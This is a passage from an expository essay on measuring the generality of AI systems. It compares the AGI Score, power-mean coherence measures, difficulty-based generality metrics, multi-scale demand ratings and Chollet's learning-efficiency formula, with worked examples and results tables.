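A power mean never falls when a score rises, and it gives 0.01 to an agent that scores 0.01 everywhere. It is better than entropy in both respects. However, it combines performance with evenness, so it cannot measure flexibility separately. Dividing the geometric mean by the arithmetic mean would isolate evenness. This ratio would be 1 for the even agent, 0.57 for the specialist and 0 for the uneven agent.

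The last two rows of the table show a weakness of the geometric mean. The uneven agent ranks below the specialist if it scores 0 on Task 5 but above it if it scores 0.01, although no user would notice the difference between those scores.

### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, made the choice between these averages a practical issue. They took their domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from statistical studies of many mental tests. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities, defined ten domains and gave each one 10 points. A total of 100 would mean that a system matches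 a well-educated adult who is highly proficient in all ten.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
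| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, four points are for working out rules from examples, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. The test of adaptation is a card-sorting game in which the player must infer an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 got half the points for working out rules, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

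GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. A tester might measure this by asking a system about the plot of a film it saw the previous weekend. GPT-5 gained most of its 30 extra points on tasks involving images, sound, mathematics and reasoning that GPT-4 had failed.

The paper describes tasks and gives examples instead of providing a fixed set of questions. A person judges whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders may arrive at different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

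*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing definitions of AGI, credits the score with fixing its list of domains in advance, so nobody can quietly drop a domain after a system does badly in it. The audit also points out that covering many domains is different from coping with new conditions, and that the choice of AI tests and weights is not independent of the AI debate, even though the psychological theory is.

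The published scores are old. The project's website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the original paper's scores. The 57% figure describes a model from August 2025, so it does not show how GPT-6 Astra or its rivals would score.

Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argued that ordinary engineering would probably close every gap except long-term memory storage, which needed a breakthrough.

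### Whether strengths should make up for gaps

Adding up scores from ten domains lets success in some make up for complete failure in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for long-term memory storage. Its speed earns it nine points, but Reynolds doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it cannot retain anything new between sessions.

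Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and they say that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would suffer from a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. But their headline number is a sum, so a weak domain lowers it only by the points lost in that domain, rather than limiting the whole as a weak engine part would.

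*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) replaces the sum with a family of power means, called AGI_p. Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and plots the results as a curve. The curve is flat for a perfectly even system and falls steeply as p decreases for an uneven one. His summary score is the curve's average height, calculated as the area under the curve divided by its width. All figures below are percentages.

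| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

(Fourati gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%, one point above the total in the current version of the paper.)

A geometric mean multiplies scores together, so GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage would make its mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny constant, and his result of 16% matches a constant of one millionth of full marks. A constant of one hundredth would give about 39%, and one billionth would give about 8%, yet no memory test could distinguish a millionth of human ability from a billionth. The 16% therefore depends mostly on the choice of constant, which also affects the area score of 24%, though less strongly.

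Fourati supports his score by comparing it with results on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% is to its results on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which were between about 10% and 18% depending on the version. GPT-4's score of 7% is close to its 6% on another hard test. These two near matches are weak evidence because the tests use different scales. In Fourati's second example, Gemini 3 Pro has an area score of 67% across 17 tests but scores 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2.

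The second example is a better argument for power means because none of the scores is zero. Across the 17 tests, GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2 against 56.5, but a lower geometric mean, about 40 against 42. The order changes because of one test, ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures how well a model understands what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 on it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2. The arithmetic mean doesn't show this gap, which anyone who wanted an agent to operate a computer would need to know about.

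Fourati goes further and argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. He points out that human abilities depend on one another and that extreme imbalances in people often go with impairment. But a severe penalty for a zero is reasonable only if other abilities depend on that domain. Suppose a deaf scientist gets full marks in nine of the ten domains and none in auditory processing. The arithmetic mean is 90%, the geometric mean, with a constant of one millionth, is 25%, and the harmonic mean is close to zero. It would be absurd to conclude that the scientist has a quarter of a general intelligence, since the abilities used in most scientific work do not depend on hearing. A severe penalty would be much easier to justify for a zero in long-term memory.

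### Whether tools can fill a gap

A system can sometimes work around a weak domain. It can search the internet instead of recalling a fact, or keep a long record of past conversations in its context window, the text a model can consider at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", and Reynolds thinks systems use them to "fake persistence". Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a long context is inefficient, can overload a model's attention and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. A search engine can find published facts, but it has no record of what a user said the day before.

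Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a system together with its tools, and point out that the human brain also consists of interconnected modules with different functions. If a brain includes a module for storing memories, an AI system can arguably include a durable store of notes. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score better than GPT-5, especially on memory, once it ran in a harness that let it act as an agent. He doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain, and suspected that even 100% would not be enough for AGI because some missing abilities are hard to test.

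The tests of memory storage are a reason to count the tools, at least in part. In these tests, a system must recall a shopping list, follow a user's preferences without a reminder or carry out a procedure it learned earlier in the week. A system that does these things with a notes file has still done them, and a person may well use a notebook for the same purpose. If the notes become too long to search or the system forgets to consult them, it will fail the test anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a workaround may fail over longer periods, but a longer test would show that directly.

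The choice of average determines how much this dispute matters. Fourati considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from zero to 30% while its other scores stay the same. This change raises the arithmetic mean of the published scores from 57% to 60%, and the geometric mean, computed with the same tiny constant, from about 15% to 54%. If a notes file were enough to produce the improvement, a tester using the geometric mean would report that adding the file more than tripled the system's general intelligence score.

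### Splitting and merging domains

Grouping the five tasks into domains changed the uneven agent's mean earlier, and splitting a task can change the other measures too. Suppose Task 1 is a game of chess, and a tester replaces it with separate tasks for openings, middlegames and endgames. Each agent scores the same on each part as it did on the whole game. The test now has seven equally weighted tasks.

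| Measure | Specialist | Even agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks at 0.6 or above | 1 of 5 → 3 of 7 | 0 of 5 → 0 of 7 | 3 of 5 → 5 of 7 |
| Effective number of tasks | 2.7 → 4.5 | 5.0 → 7.0 | 3.2 → 5.2 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.28 → 0.49 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Geometric mean | 0.16 → 0.27 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

The specialist's mean is now almost as high as the even agent's, although its abilities have not changed. The uneven agent's mean is now higher than the even agent's. If the tester had split Task 5 instead, the uneven agent's mean would have fallen to 0.36. A tester could therefore make either the even or the uneven agent rank higher by choosing which task to split, without changing any scores.

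One remedy is to divide the weight along with the task, so that each part of chess counts for a third as much as chess did. This restores the original arithmetic and geometric means and the original share of tasks passed, but it makes the entropy measure worse. The specialist's large share from chess becomes three medium-sized shares, which raises the specialist's effective number of tasks to 5.9. The specialist then counts as broader than the uneven agent, which does three different tasks well but has an effective number of 4.8.

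Dividing the weights also works only when an agent is equally good at all the parts. In practice, agents are better at some parts of a domain than others, and an average hides the difference. In an appendix, Fourati recalculates GPT-5's domain scores as geometric means of narrower abilities. Auditory processing falls from 60% to almost zero, because the model could transcribe speech but failed the small tests of rhythm, musical judgement and speech sounds. On-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if every narrower ability counts equally. Fourati concludes that the original scores are too generous. Another explanation is that finer divisions produce more zeros, and that almost any system would score near zero under a geometric mean if the tester divided its abilities finely enough.

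The AGI Score is a real example of this problem. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* describes an earlier list of 16 broad human abilities by Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. That list counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, whereas the AGI Score counts them as two. Merging them would give GPT-5 a single memory score of 20%, the average of its current 0% and 40%. With nine domains instead of ten, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 61% and its geometric mean from about 15% to 54%, even though its memory would be no better.

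Domains can also overlap, so one weakness can lower scores in several of them. Eight of the ten points for working memory require a system to handle sound, images or a combination of media. GPT-5 earned the other two, which involve only text. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do 15 to 40 points better on a visual reasoning test when they receive the puzzles as written descriptions, which suggests that they often fail to perceive the puzzles correctly. Poor vision therefore lowers GPT-5's scores for working memory and reasoning as well as for visual processing. Each domain has a nominal weight of 10%, but perception affects more of the total score than the 20% assigned to visual and auditory processing.

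Research on human cognition doesn't provide a single correct way to divide abilities into domains either. Burnell and colleagues also use ten categories, but they leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They treat knowledge of the world as part of memory, and have no separate categories for mathematics or for reading and writing. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, so these strengths would probably count for less under their categories. Testers could avoid choosing domains by ranking tasks by difficulty instead, if they could find one scale of difficulty for very different tasks.

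## Measuring generality by the difficulty of the tasks solved

If a tester can rank tasks by difficulty, a system's failures can help show how general it is, even without dividing the tasks into domains. A pocket calculator fails when the numbers are too long for it, but people still regard it as a general multiplier. They would not say the same of a calculator that could multiply only even numbers. *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) uses this comparison to argue that generality depends on why a system fails. The first calculator fails at problems beyond its capacity, but the second also fails at easy ones.

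Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) developed the fullest version of this idea in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They call an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. They measure the level separately and call it capability.

### Why variance is a poor measure

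A simpler approach would be to calculate the variance of an agent's scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Low variance means that the scores are even. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue against this approach with an example in which two agents take six tests of four questions each, and both answer 15 of the 24 questions correctly. The first agent's scores are close together, with a variance of 0.016. The second agent fails two tests completely, and its scores have a variance of 0.203.

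The first agent therefore looks more general. However, the second answers easy questions reliably and gets worse only as they become harder. The first is equally unreliable at every level of difficulty, and it fails every question in one of the four subjects.

Comparing variances assumes that equal scores on different tests are worth the same, which is rarely true. The result also depends on how the tester groups the questions. If the tester scores all 24 questions individually, the two agents have the same variance, because the variance of right-or-wrong answers depends only on the share that are right. Variance also ignores difficulty. Most competent agents do better on easy tests than on hard ones, so even a very general agent will have a high variance if the tests range widely in difficulty.

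Like entropy, variance ignores the level of performance. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, an earlier version of their paper, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) calculated "regularity", defined as 1 divided by the variance, for several invented agents. An agent that scored zero on all 100 problems had perfect regularity.

Psychologists usually avoid some of these problems by leaving out questions that everyone or no one can answer, since these don't help rank people. For machines, the very easy questions are worth keeping, because a specialised program may fail them.

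### From a curve to a number

The tester assigns each task a difficulty h ≥ 0. ψ(h) is the share of tasks at difficulty h that the agent solves, or its average score if the tasks allow partial credit. Plotting ψ(h) against h gives the agent's characteristic curve, which usually starts near 1 and falls as tasks get harder.

Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it has a capability of 5. Unlike an average score, capability counts each stretch of the difficulty scale equally, however many tasks it contains. Doubling the number of easy tasks would raise most agents' average scores but leave their capability about the same.

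The next step is to weight each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

For a given capability, M is lowest when all the successes are at the easy end of the scale, where it equals Ψ²/2. Spread, S, measures how far the agent is from that ideal:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. An agent that solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none above it has a spread of zero and therefore infinite generality.

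Suppose the curve never rises, and an agent has a breaking point that varies from task to task, so that it solves any task easier than its breaking point at that moment. Capability is then the average breaking point, and spread is the breaking point's standard deviation, which measures how much it varies. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this for normally distributed breaking points, and the same algebra works for other distributions.

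### Four agents with the same capability

Suppose difficulties run from 0 to 10 and three agents all have a capability of 5. The first solves everything below difficulty 5, so its M is 12.5 and its spread is √(25 − 25), or 0. The second solves half the tasks at every level, so its M is 25 and its spread is √(50 − 25), or 5. The third solves only the tasks above difficulty 5, so its M is 37.5 and its spread is √(75 − 25), or about 7.07.

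| Agent | M | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything below 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Success falls steadily from 100% at 0 to zero at 10 | 16.7 | 2.89 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Solves half at every level | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Solves only tasks above 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

With equal numbers of tasks at every level, all four agents would have the same average score, 50%.

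The last column makes results comparable between tests with different difficulty scales. If the highest difficulty is q, an agent with a flat curve has a squared spread of Ψ(q − Ψ), and the worst possible agent has twice that. The normalisation compares an agent's squared spread with these two values:

r = (S² − S²flat) / (S²worst − S²flat)

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then take the square root of r and reverse its sign. As printed, their formula fails for the most general agents, because r is negative whenever an agent's spread is lower than that of a flat curve. Getting the intended range of −1 to 1 requires taking the root of r's absolute value and restoring the sign before reversing it, as in the table. A positive result means that the agent's successes lean towards the easier tasks, and a negative one towards the harder tasks.

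A fully general agent that solves one task also solves every easier one. If two agents are fully general, the more capable one can do everything the other can. An agent can also become more capable without losing generality. If its whole curve moves two levels up the difficulty scale, and it solves all the tasks below its old starting point, its capability increases by 2 and its spread stays the same.

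### Mazes, letters, pictures and smells

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested the measure on people, animals and machines. In one experiment, 496 people solved 23 mazes by finding routes that collected as many dots as possible. Maze difficulty depended on features such as size, dot density and the number of steps. Mean normalised generality was only 0.31, and about 13% of participants had negative scores, which means they tended to fail on easier mazes. Some of them may have used strategies that suited only certain mazes, such as always heading for the nearest dots or staying near the middle.

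In a conventional factor analysis of the same results, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, so there was no dominant general factor. Some individuals were still very general by the new measure, but the g factor cannot identify them because it is a property of the group.

The letter-series experiment compared 48 people with 12 computer programs. Each problem showed a sequence of letters and asked for the next letter or a missing one. The experiment measured a problem's difficulty by combining the length of a program that could produce the sequence with that program's running time. Two of the programs tested looked for arithmetic progressions. They had high capability scores, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most people, because they could solve difficult series that followed the expected pattern but failed simple ones that didn't. MagicHaskeller, which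 was not designed for letter series, was about as capable and as general as the average person.

In the combined results of another set of 140 experiments, however, simple learning programs were about as capable as people but more general.

For object recognition, the researchers used existing data from people, macaque monkeys and six artificial neural networks. Each subject saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People had the highest capability and generality. People and monkeys always scored above 0.6 on the least distorted images, whereas none of the networks did so consistently. But the comparison is weak evidence about how general the networks were, because the images covered a narrow range of difficulties, and the human results combined data from 1,472 people while the monkey results came from only five animals.

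Ten rats took a memory test that required them to distinguish a new smell from one they had encountered before. Difficulty was the number of smells to remember, up to 72. Researchers often score this test by counting correct answers until the first mistake, which assumes that performance is good up to some limit and then collapses. A fixed memory limit did not fit these results well. Mean generality was only 0.28, and most of the rats had almost flat curves, so the number of smells was a poor predictor of whether a rat would succeed.

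### Generality in video games

Video games are a harder case because they have no obvious common scale of difficulty. A game with more enemies is not necessarily harder than one with fewer. Researchers can instead estimate difficulty from players' results.

In their 2020 paper, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo did this for two sets of game results. The first covered about 40 AI techniques on 49 Atari games. The second came from the 2015 General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition, in which 23 programs played 49 games with five levels each. The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the players' ability and the tasks' difficulty from the same table of results. A game counts as difficult if only the most capable techniques succeed at it.

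Their measure of generality differs from the 2021 version. They calculate the variance of an agent's scores on tasks of similar difficulty, add up these variances and divide 1 by the total. This correctly gives infinite generality to an agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. But an agent that fails every easy task and solves every hard one also has no variance within any level of difficulty, so it gets infinite generality too. The 2021 formula corrects this by giving that agent the lowest possible generality.

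The main finding was that techniques with higher ability tended to have less even scores, but ability had almost no relationship with generality. Ability's correlation with regularity was −0.68 for Atari and −0.84 for GVGAI, while its correlation with generality was −0.16 and −0.03. A tester looking only at variance might have concluded that progress came from specialisation, when much of the unevenness reflected the difficulty of the games.

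One GVGAI program, AIJim, had high generality but low regularity, because its failures followed difficulty fairly closely. NovTea's scores were more even, but its generality was medium to low.

Some games did not fit the model. *Tennis* had the highest estimated difficulty on Atari, but weaker techniques were slightly more likely to succeed at it than stronger ones. Playing well requires complicated behaviour before a program receives any reward, while a program can avoid large penalties by never serving.

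The researchers also had to exclude seven Atari games, including *Ms. Pac-Man*, on which every technique fell short of human performance, and one, *Krull*, on which every technique exceeded it. The method cannot assign a difficulty to a game when all the techniques fail or all succeed, even though such games help to show what an agent can and cannot do.

### Whether generality falls as capability rises

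Charles Spearman, the psychologist who first described the g factor, thought it was weaker in more able groups. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied his idea to individuals, asking whether agents become less general as they become more capable. They calculated a correlation for each experiment.

| Tasks | Subjects | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
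| Letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | people, macaques and 6 networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Memory for smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises, neighbour difficulty | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises, tree difficulty | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Chess tournament, 2005 | 12 programs | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Atari, compared with a human | 23 AI systems and a human reference | 0.88 | −0.01 |
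| Atari, ranked results | 23 AI systems and a human reference | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| GVGAI | 23 programs | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | people, chimpanzees and orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

Capable agents showed no general tendency to be more specialised. The only clearly negative correlation between capability and generality came from one of the two iris analyses. Most of the other correlations were close to zero, which suggests that capability and generality are different properties.

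This does not refute Spearman's original hypothesis, which was about correlations among tests in groups of people. Some of the results are also weak. A correlation from ten rats is very uncertain, and the 0.92 for object recognition comes from only eight groups. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the design of that experiment may have produced the correlation.

### Where the difficulty scale comes from

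Intrinsic difficulty depends on properties of the task, such as the size of a maze or the amount of distortion in a picture, so it does not change when new agents take the test. Population-based difficulty depends on how other agents perform, so a task is hard if few of them can do it.

Population-based difficulty is easier to obtain for very different tasks, but adding agents can change it. If a developer adds 100 copies of a program that solves certain hard tasks and fails at easy ones to the population, the hard tasks will look easy, and agents that used to look general may look specialised. This is a particular problem for AI because programs are easy to copy.

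Intrinsic difficulty avoids that problem, but the results may conflict depending on how difficulty is defined. In the iris experiment, 419 programs used measurements of petals and sepals to identify the species of 150 flowers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues first defined a flower's difficulty as the number of its ten most similar neighbours that belonged to a different species. They then redefined it as the number of steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower. Under the first definition, the most capable program was a neural network and the most general was a type of decision tree. Under the second, the most capable was a linear discriminant and the most general was a support vector machine. The correlation between capability and generality also changed from −0.32 to 0.11, although each program's answers were the same in both analyses.

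Even stretching or compressing a single scale can change the results. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, an early report on the measure, notes that changing difficulty to a logarithmic scale changes an agent's capability. This rescaling can also change which of two agents is more general. Suppose one agent solves everything below difficulty 1 and half the tasks from 1 to 3, while another solves everything below 6 and half the tasks from 6 to 9. Their spreads are 1 and 1.5, so the first agent is more general. If each difficulty h is replaced with log₂(1 + h), the spreads become about 0.50 and 0.26, and the second agent is more general, even though the tasks are still in the same order of difficulty. The ranking therefore depends on whether a step from 1 to 2 is as large as a step from 8 to 9, and for many tasks no one knows how to determine that.

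Guessing on multiple-choice questions can lower an agent's measured generality. An agent that knows every answer below difficulty 5 and guesses among four options above it will get about a quarter of the harder questions right. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, these correct guesses increase its spread from 0 to about 2.2 and lower its normalised generality from 1 to 0.89.

The measure also doesn't capture how capable an agent is. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe two agents, one that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and another that does so only up to difficulty 2. Both have infinite generality, even though the first can do far more. An agent that fails every task also has a spread of zero, so the basic formula gives it infinite generality too. The normalised formula is undefined for this agent, because it divides zero by zero. Anyone using the measure therefore has to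 report capability alongside generality.

A narrow system can also score highly if all the tasks are similar. The competitors in the chess experiment were 12 computer programs, and the difficulty of a game was the opponent's final score in the tournament. Their mean normalised generality was 0.73, which only means that they usually did better against weaker opponents. The winner, Zappa, won every game except one, a draw with the program that finished last.

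If chess made up a tenth of the tasks at every difficulty level and the rest were translation, arithmetic and other work, a perfect chess engine would solve 10% of the tasks at each level. Its curve would be flat, and its normalised generality would be zero. This is a sensible result, but it requires the tester to put chess games and translations on the same difficulty scale.

Each experiment with intrinsic difficulty used only one kind of task, such as mazes or smell tests, so it didn't have to compare difficulty across different kinds of tasks. It measured how consistently agents performed that one kind. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually find a universal measure of difficulty, perhaps one based on the resources needed to find a solution.

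### Rating tasks on many scales

A task can be hard in different ways. A question about medieval law may require specialist knowledge but little reasoning, while a logic puzzle may require the reverse. An agent may fail a long list of simple sums only because it has many chances to make a mistake. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), again including Hernández-Orallo, therefore replace the single difficulty scale with 18 separate ones.

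Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Another five cover areas of knowledge. The last two record how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

For example, in one well-known psychological test, a girl leaves a marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. The test-taker must say where she will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this task might rate 4 for understanding minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

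They wrote detailed instructions for each scale and had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing AI tests. Five people rated a sample for comparison and discussed their ratings until they agreed. The model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

The ratings also showed that some tests do not measure what their names suggest. A set of civil service examination questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but answering them also takes considerable ability on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time contain almost no questions in which that reasoning is difficult.

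Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and, for each ability, plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand. At each level they used only questions whose other demands were no higher than that level. They defined a model's ability as the area under its curve, which is usually about the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. This applies the capability measure from the 2021 paper to one demand at a time.

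For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower its average below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike the average, the ability score is meant to describe the model independently of the particular set of questions.

The resulting profiles show that larger models generally have more knowledge. Models that write out their reasoning before answering do better at logic and mathematics, at identifying relevant information, and apparently at understanding people's minds. The last result is less certain because it comes from only about 300 questions.

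A model's ability profile can explain why it fails a task. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it has only half the ability required on the second scale, even though its average ability exceeds the task's average demand.

### Predicting success on new tasks

To check whether the ratings were useful, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict which questions each language model would answer correctly. They compared it with a fine-tuned Llama model and a model that used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), both of which worked directly from the wording of the questions.

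The table shows how well each method separated successes from failures. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The numbers in brackets are calibration errors, which measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the actual success rates.

| Questions | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.805 (0.032) |
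| From new tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.740 (0.047) |

The demand ratings separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, and only slightly better on new ones. Their clearest advantage was calibration, which matters to a user who needs to know whether a system has a 60% or a 90% chance of success. When the researchers withheld entire benchmarks from training, the demand ratings' score fell to 0.75, but the alternatives did much worse. Once the questions had ratings, training the predictor took about four seconds for each language model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

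GPT-4o both rated the questions and was among the 15 models tested, which could have biased the results. If it simply gave high ratings to questions it found difficult, its own results would be unusually easy to predict. Its results were the easiest to predict of any model's, but this was also true for the two methods that did not use its ratings, so this bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

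A more serious limitation is that the existing questions can become too easy to distinguish the best systems, a problem known as saturation. OpenAI's o1 already answered 84% of them correctly, and the best models often succeeded even at level 5. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* quotes the study as saying that the method addresses saturation. The scales have no upper limit, so researchers can always add harder levels, but measuring today's much stronger models properly would require harder questions. The question set also consists entirely of text and includes few tasks in which an agent has to act and respond to changing conditions.

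The profiles do not provide a single generality score either. A tester could calculate the spread of each curve or count how many of the 18 abilities exceed some level, but counting would bring back the problems of choosing and weighting domains. Comparing abilities across scales also assumes that level 4 in logic is as demanding as level 4 in social knowledge. But predicting whether a system will succeed at a particular task does not require combining the scales into one number.

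Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that *Nature* later published the study. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* describes a collaborative project that researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft and Princeton have started around the questions and ratings. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the study's co-authors, proposes extending the method to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

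Other researchers have used the scales to test models with fewer questions. *Scales++* (2025) rates a benchmark's questions on 16 of the 18 scales, leaving out how unusual a task is and how long it takes, and uses these ratings to choose a smaller set for testing.

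## Measuring flexibility by how fast new tasks are learned

A success rate measures what a system can do at the time of the test, but not how much practice or built-in knowledge it needed to get there. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that skill alone is therefore not a valid measure of intelligence. If developers know a task in advance, they can write their own knowledge of it into the program, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or train the program on more data about it. Either method can raise the system's skill at that task without making it any better at handling new ones.

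Chollet uses a lookup table as an example of gaining skill through data. The table stores situations from a video game with a good action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. The program barely generalises, but developers with unlimited data could fill the table until it played well. Chollet saw a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

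Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise unfamiliar tasks for the same time, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

### Chollet's formula

The formula gives a system a score for each task and averages the scores over a set of tasks:

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

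- The set of tasks is the scope, which the tester has to choose.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning everything the system encounters while learning the task, including feedback. Its probability is p(C). The sum covers only the curricula that lead to success, so a system that learns the task half the time gets half the credit.
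- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains when it starts.
- E stands for experience, the relevant information that the system receives while learning and that is still new to it.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the system can get neither from its priors nor from the simplest program that handles the training situations perfectly.

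Chollet measures the last three by the length of computer programs. H(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is already available. Let Sol be the shortest program that solves the task, S₀ the system before it starts learning, Sₜ the system at step t, and Train the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. Then:

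P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | S₀)] / H(Sol)

E = Σ [H(Sol | Sₜ) − H(Sol | Sₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

GD = H(Sol | Train, S₀) / H(Sol)

Suppose the shortest program that plays a card game well is 1,000 bits long, and two systems each start with 200 of those bits. Each of four lessons contains another 100 relevant bits. The remaining 400 bits concern situations that never come up in the lessons, so the systems have to work them out. For both systems, P is 0.2 and GD is 0.4.

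The fast learner takes in each lesson in one pass. It receives 400 bits of new information in all, so E is 0.4. The slow learner takes in only 25 bits at a time and goes through each lesson four times. It receives 100 bits of new information on the first pass, then 75, 50 and 25. That adds up to 250 bits per lesson and 1,000 in all, so E is 1. Both systems always succeed and end up equally skilled. With ω and θ set to 1, the fast learner scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.67, and the slow learner scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 1), or 0.33.

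The slow learner needed four times as many lessons as the fast learner, but its score is half as high, not a quarter, because repeated lessons contain less that is new to it and the two systems have equal priors. If the fast learner succeeded only half the time, its score would be 0.33, the same as the slow learner's.

Suppose a programmer builds 900 of the 1,000 bits into a third system, which plays as well as the others. The system has at most 100 bits left to work out, so GD cannot exceed 0.1 and the score cannot exceed 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. A chess engine that contains a complete solution from the start would score zero at chess, however strong it was.

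Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system. H is uncomputable, which means that no program can find the shortest program for every possible case, and P, E and GD all depend on it. A tester could estimate p(C) by training a system many times. The tester chooses ω, θ and the scope. Chollet wrote of using a "computable approximation" and conceded that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would be impractical.

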